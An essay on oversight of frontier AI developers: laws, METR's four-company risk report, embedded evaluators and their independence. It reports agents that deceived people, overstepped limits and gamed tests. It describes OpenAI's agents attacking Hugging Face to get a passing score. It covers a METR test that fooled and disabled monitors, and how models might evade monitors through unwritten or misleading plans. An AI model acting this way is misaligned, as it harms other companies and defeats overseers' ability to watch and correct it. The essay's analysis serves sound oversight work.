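The European code comes closest to what Apollo had assumed. A developer that signs it must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or the developer looked early for an evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do the work. Developers may show compliance with the AI Act by following the code or in another way.

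SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed to encourage audits by giving developers some protection in lawsuits if they volunteered to be certified by private bodies approved by the state. This would create a market for auditors, but developers would be tempted to choose lenient ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord as a signal that the government would not regulate for now. Evaluators told NPR that, without uniform rules, their relationship with the companies they assess is lopsided.

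Alfour was therefore wrong that no regulation exists, but mostly right that none compels action on a bad result. None of these laws sets a test score above which a developer must hold a model back. Signatories to the European code are expected to go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own published framework. This gives some legal force to if-then commitments like Anthropic's, but the developer writes the framework and can revise it, as Anthropic did repeatedly.

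The laws also lend some support to critics who say that governments prefer simpler triggers than capability tests. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk. Anyone can check whether a model exceeds such a threshold without testing what it can do. Evaluations then help determine what a developer covered by the law should do.

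Governments can also act after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can give all developers a reason to be careful, but it can't prevent the harm that led to it.

### Whether an outside test has ever held back a model

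Alfour believed that no outside evaluation had forced a company to act, and that no company had blocked, delayed or constrained a model because of one. Since he wrote, OpenAI has limited access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos Preview. But OpenAI acted on its own tests and Anthropic on its own judgement, and the public record doesn't show that an outside result was decisive in any of these cases.

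The claim is too strong if it includes lesser constraints. When Anthropic decided to protect Claude Opus 4 more heavily, its evidence included three days of questioning by specialists from Deloitte. OpenAI drew on SecureBio's questions and seven invited experts when it rated ChatGPT agent "High". Companies seldom reveal which evidence changed their minds, so outside tests may have had more influence than anyone can show. Still, the developers had invited these outsiders and were free to ignore them, which supports Alfour's point about force.

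### METR's report on four developers

An evaluator usually tests one model shortly before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, instead assessed four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI agents and how fast its models were improving.

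METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity:

| | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own systems, and information from the companies | Agents were strong at software work that is cheap to check, and much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
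| **Motive** | Incidents that companies reported publicly or privately, cheating on METR's tests, and the incentives created by training | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them |
| **Opportunity** | Information about monitoring, and an attempt by a METR researcher to defeat Anthropic's monitors | Monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and could be fooled or disabled |

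METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

In an unusual experiment on monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems and played the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. A leading model of the time had to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that such a model would find the monitors very hard to defeat. That conclusion will no longer hold if future models can plan without writing anything down, or learn to write misleading plans.

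Overall, METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

About seven weeks after the report came out, OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages and attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched these agents for a test, so they don't fit METR's definition exactly, but they organised themselves and attacked another company without permission. Their motive, getting a passing score, matched METR's description. The attack doesn't refute the claim that agents couldn't hide from an active investigation, because OpenAI was not investigating at the time, but it does show how much that claim depends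 on someone investigating.

The report therefore gave a useful warning by studying companies rather than a single model just before its release. The report's weaknesses come mainly from the agreements that made it possible. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use, but had no right to approve the public report itself. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

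Any company could also have left the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company missing from the report refused to take part, was never invited, or left when the findings looked bad. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, to keep good working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not fully defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although these would help a customer or a regulator.

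### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

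Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. A test of the finished model comes too late to prevent harm like the Hugging Face attack, and it can't reveal weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of a model.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with banking, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's analogy is weakest on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. An evaluator without authority can still investigate and publish its findings, but only while the company keeps its promise.

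Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company.

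| Evaluator | Subject | Size or length | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people | Nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to and can ask for redactions |
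| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Access only to approved models, documents and researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitors | Not given | Narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not given | The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

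Many researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She wanted evaluators to interview staff because employees can point out what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

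The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some research teams and give each evaluator different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the conditions the article criticises largely match those the evaluators themselves published.

Some of those conditions favour the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain publicly how its work was limited as an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes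 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This is much better for readers than the silent exit in METR's pilot, because they at least learn that something is missing.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. His assessment seems fair. Four months of work on selected questions could uncover a good deal, but a team that sees only material it has requested and the company has approved is less likely to find a problem nobody suspected.

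Formal access is also of little use to evaluators if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could make evaluators' interviews less informative.

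### Who pays and who knows whom

Evaluators need money as well as access. Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator's independence include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The company nevertheless chose Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator, and pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is big enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, but it has other business with the company that it could lose. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

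Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of independence. But he thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

Philanthropic funding avoids direct payment by developers but creates other conflicts of interest. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, observes that the same funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so opponents can accuse the lobbyists of seeking work for their friends. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary service companies, while governments and civil society decide what to commission. This would separate testing from lobbying, but evaluators would still have a reason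 to please developers if developers chose and paid them. A regulator could charge developers a fee and choose the evaluator itself, which would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient one.

Personal ties are harder to remove. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Alfour worries that evaluators with the same background as developers will share their blind spots and want to seem reasonable to their friends.

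In a comment on Alfour's essay, one reader replied that few people have the necessary expertise and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise. The reader thought critics should judge evaluators by their actions instead of their acquaintances. Alfour answered that companies hide their conduct, so associations are useful evidence even if they prove nothing.

The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. It publicly found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to do. But METR also admits, in its account of the four-company report, that the need for good relationships affected what it left out. AISI doesn't rely on companies or donors for its budget, and it published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software suppliers,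 but it still needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds and funding would probably be a better safeguard than searching for one that is perfectly independent.

### Evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks much of this debate has started in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that an auditor needs a precise claim to check, and that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. If a company reports good scores on alignment tests, for example, outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests.

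She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists before they work like auditors. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She expects three benefits:

- Companies could copy one another's methods. They mostly learn about rivals' safety work from public documents, because legal and social barriers make private exchanges difficult.
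- Scientists outside the companies could help to write safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. A report that gives only a verdict doesn't show whether the investigation was competent, so a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

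The last point addresses Alfour's concern. Readers who can examine the evidence have less need to know who an evaluator's friends are. They would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to rely on it to get every difficult judgement right.

The main obstacle is secrecy. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. It also wants evaluators to share their evidence as well as their conclusions, but the best evidence may be confidential. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions. Even without a veto over the conclusions, a company can withhold what readers need to check them. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. She concedes that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the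 prompts and code behind its analysis.

Cotra's argument is convincing for broad questions, such as how likely a company is to lose control of its models. It is weaker for narrow facts that an auditor could check now, without a mature science of AI risk, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet or whether a company's bioweapon filters cover all its traffic. Anthropic's filters were missing from contractor conversations for eleven months, and a routine audit might have found the gap earlier. Cotra also sees a valuable role for audits, so developers could start with these simple checks while investigators gather evidence on the harder questions.

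### When nothing follows a worrying result

Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, warned that each alarming result that nobody acts on makes the next one easier to ignore. If the results of the time showed serious danger, he argued, releasing the models was a scandal, and evaluators should have objected much more forcefully. If they showed only where the technology was heading, as he believed, dramatic reports about current models were misleading. Either way, he thought, evaluators would lose credibility. Sceptics could later point out that evaluators had worried about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that it did no great harm.

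The incentives make this worse. A frightening result attracts press attention, and can even help a developer by suggesting that its model is powerful. Leicht thinks a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves 50% of the time, so evaluators get little reward for measuring propensity carefully. People also interpret the same result in opposite ways. Those worried about scheming conclude that the model can scheme, while sceptics conclude that it did what the testers' prompt led it to do.

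Events since then have weakened part of his argument. Developers added safeguards after worrying results in biology and restricted models after worrying results in cyber security, which gave later warnings some credibility. But they acted under their own policies, and his concern still applies to findings that no policy covers. METR's May 2026 report found that internal agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, but no rule required any of the four companies to respond.

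Leicht's remedy is for each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from no release to release without limits. Someone would also have to state whether the result concerns the current model or the general direction of progress. Outsiders could then check later who had been right. METR's report did separate its assessment of current agents from its expectations for the next few months, but its summary recommended regular assessments across the industry, not specific limits on any model. Leicht recognises that evaluators may not want to make such recommendations and suggests that a neutral body could make them instead. Using a neutral body is probably safer as long as evaluators need a company's permission to come back.
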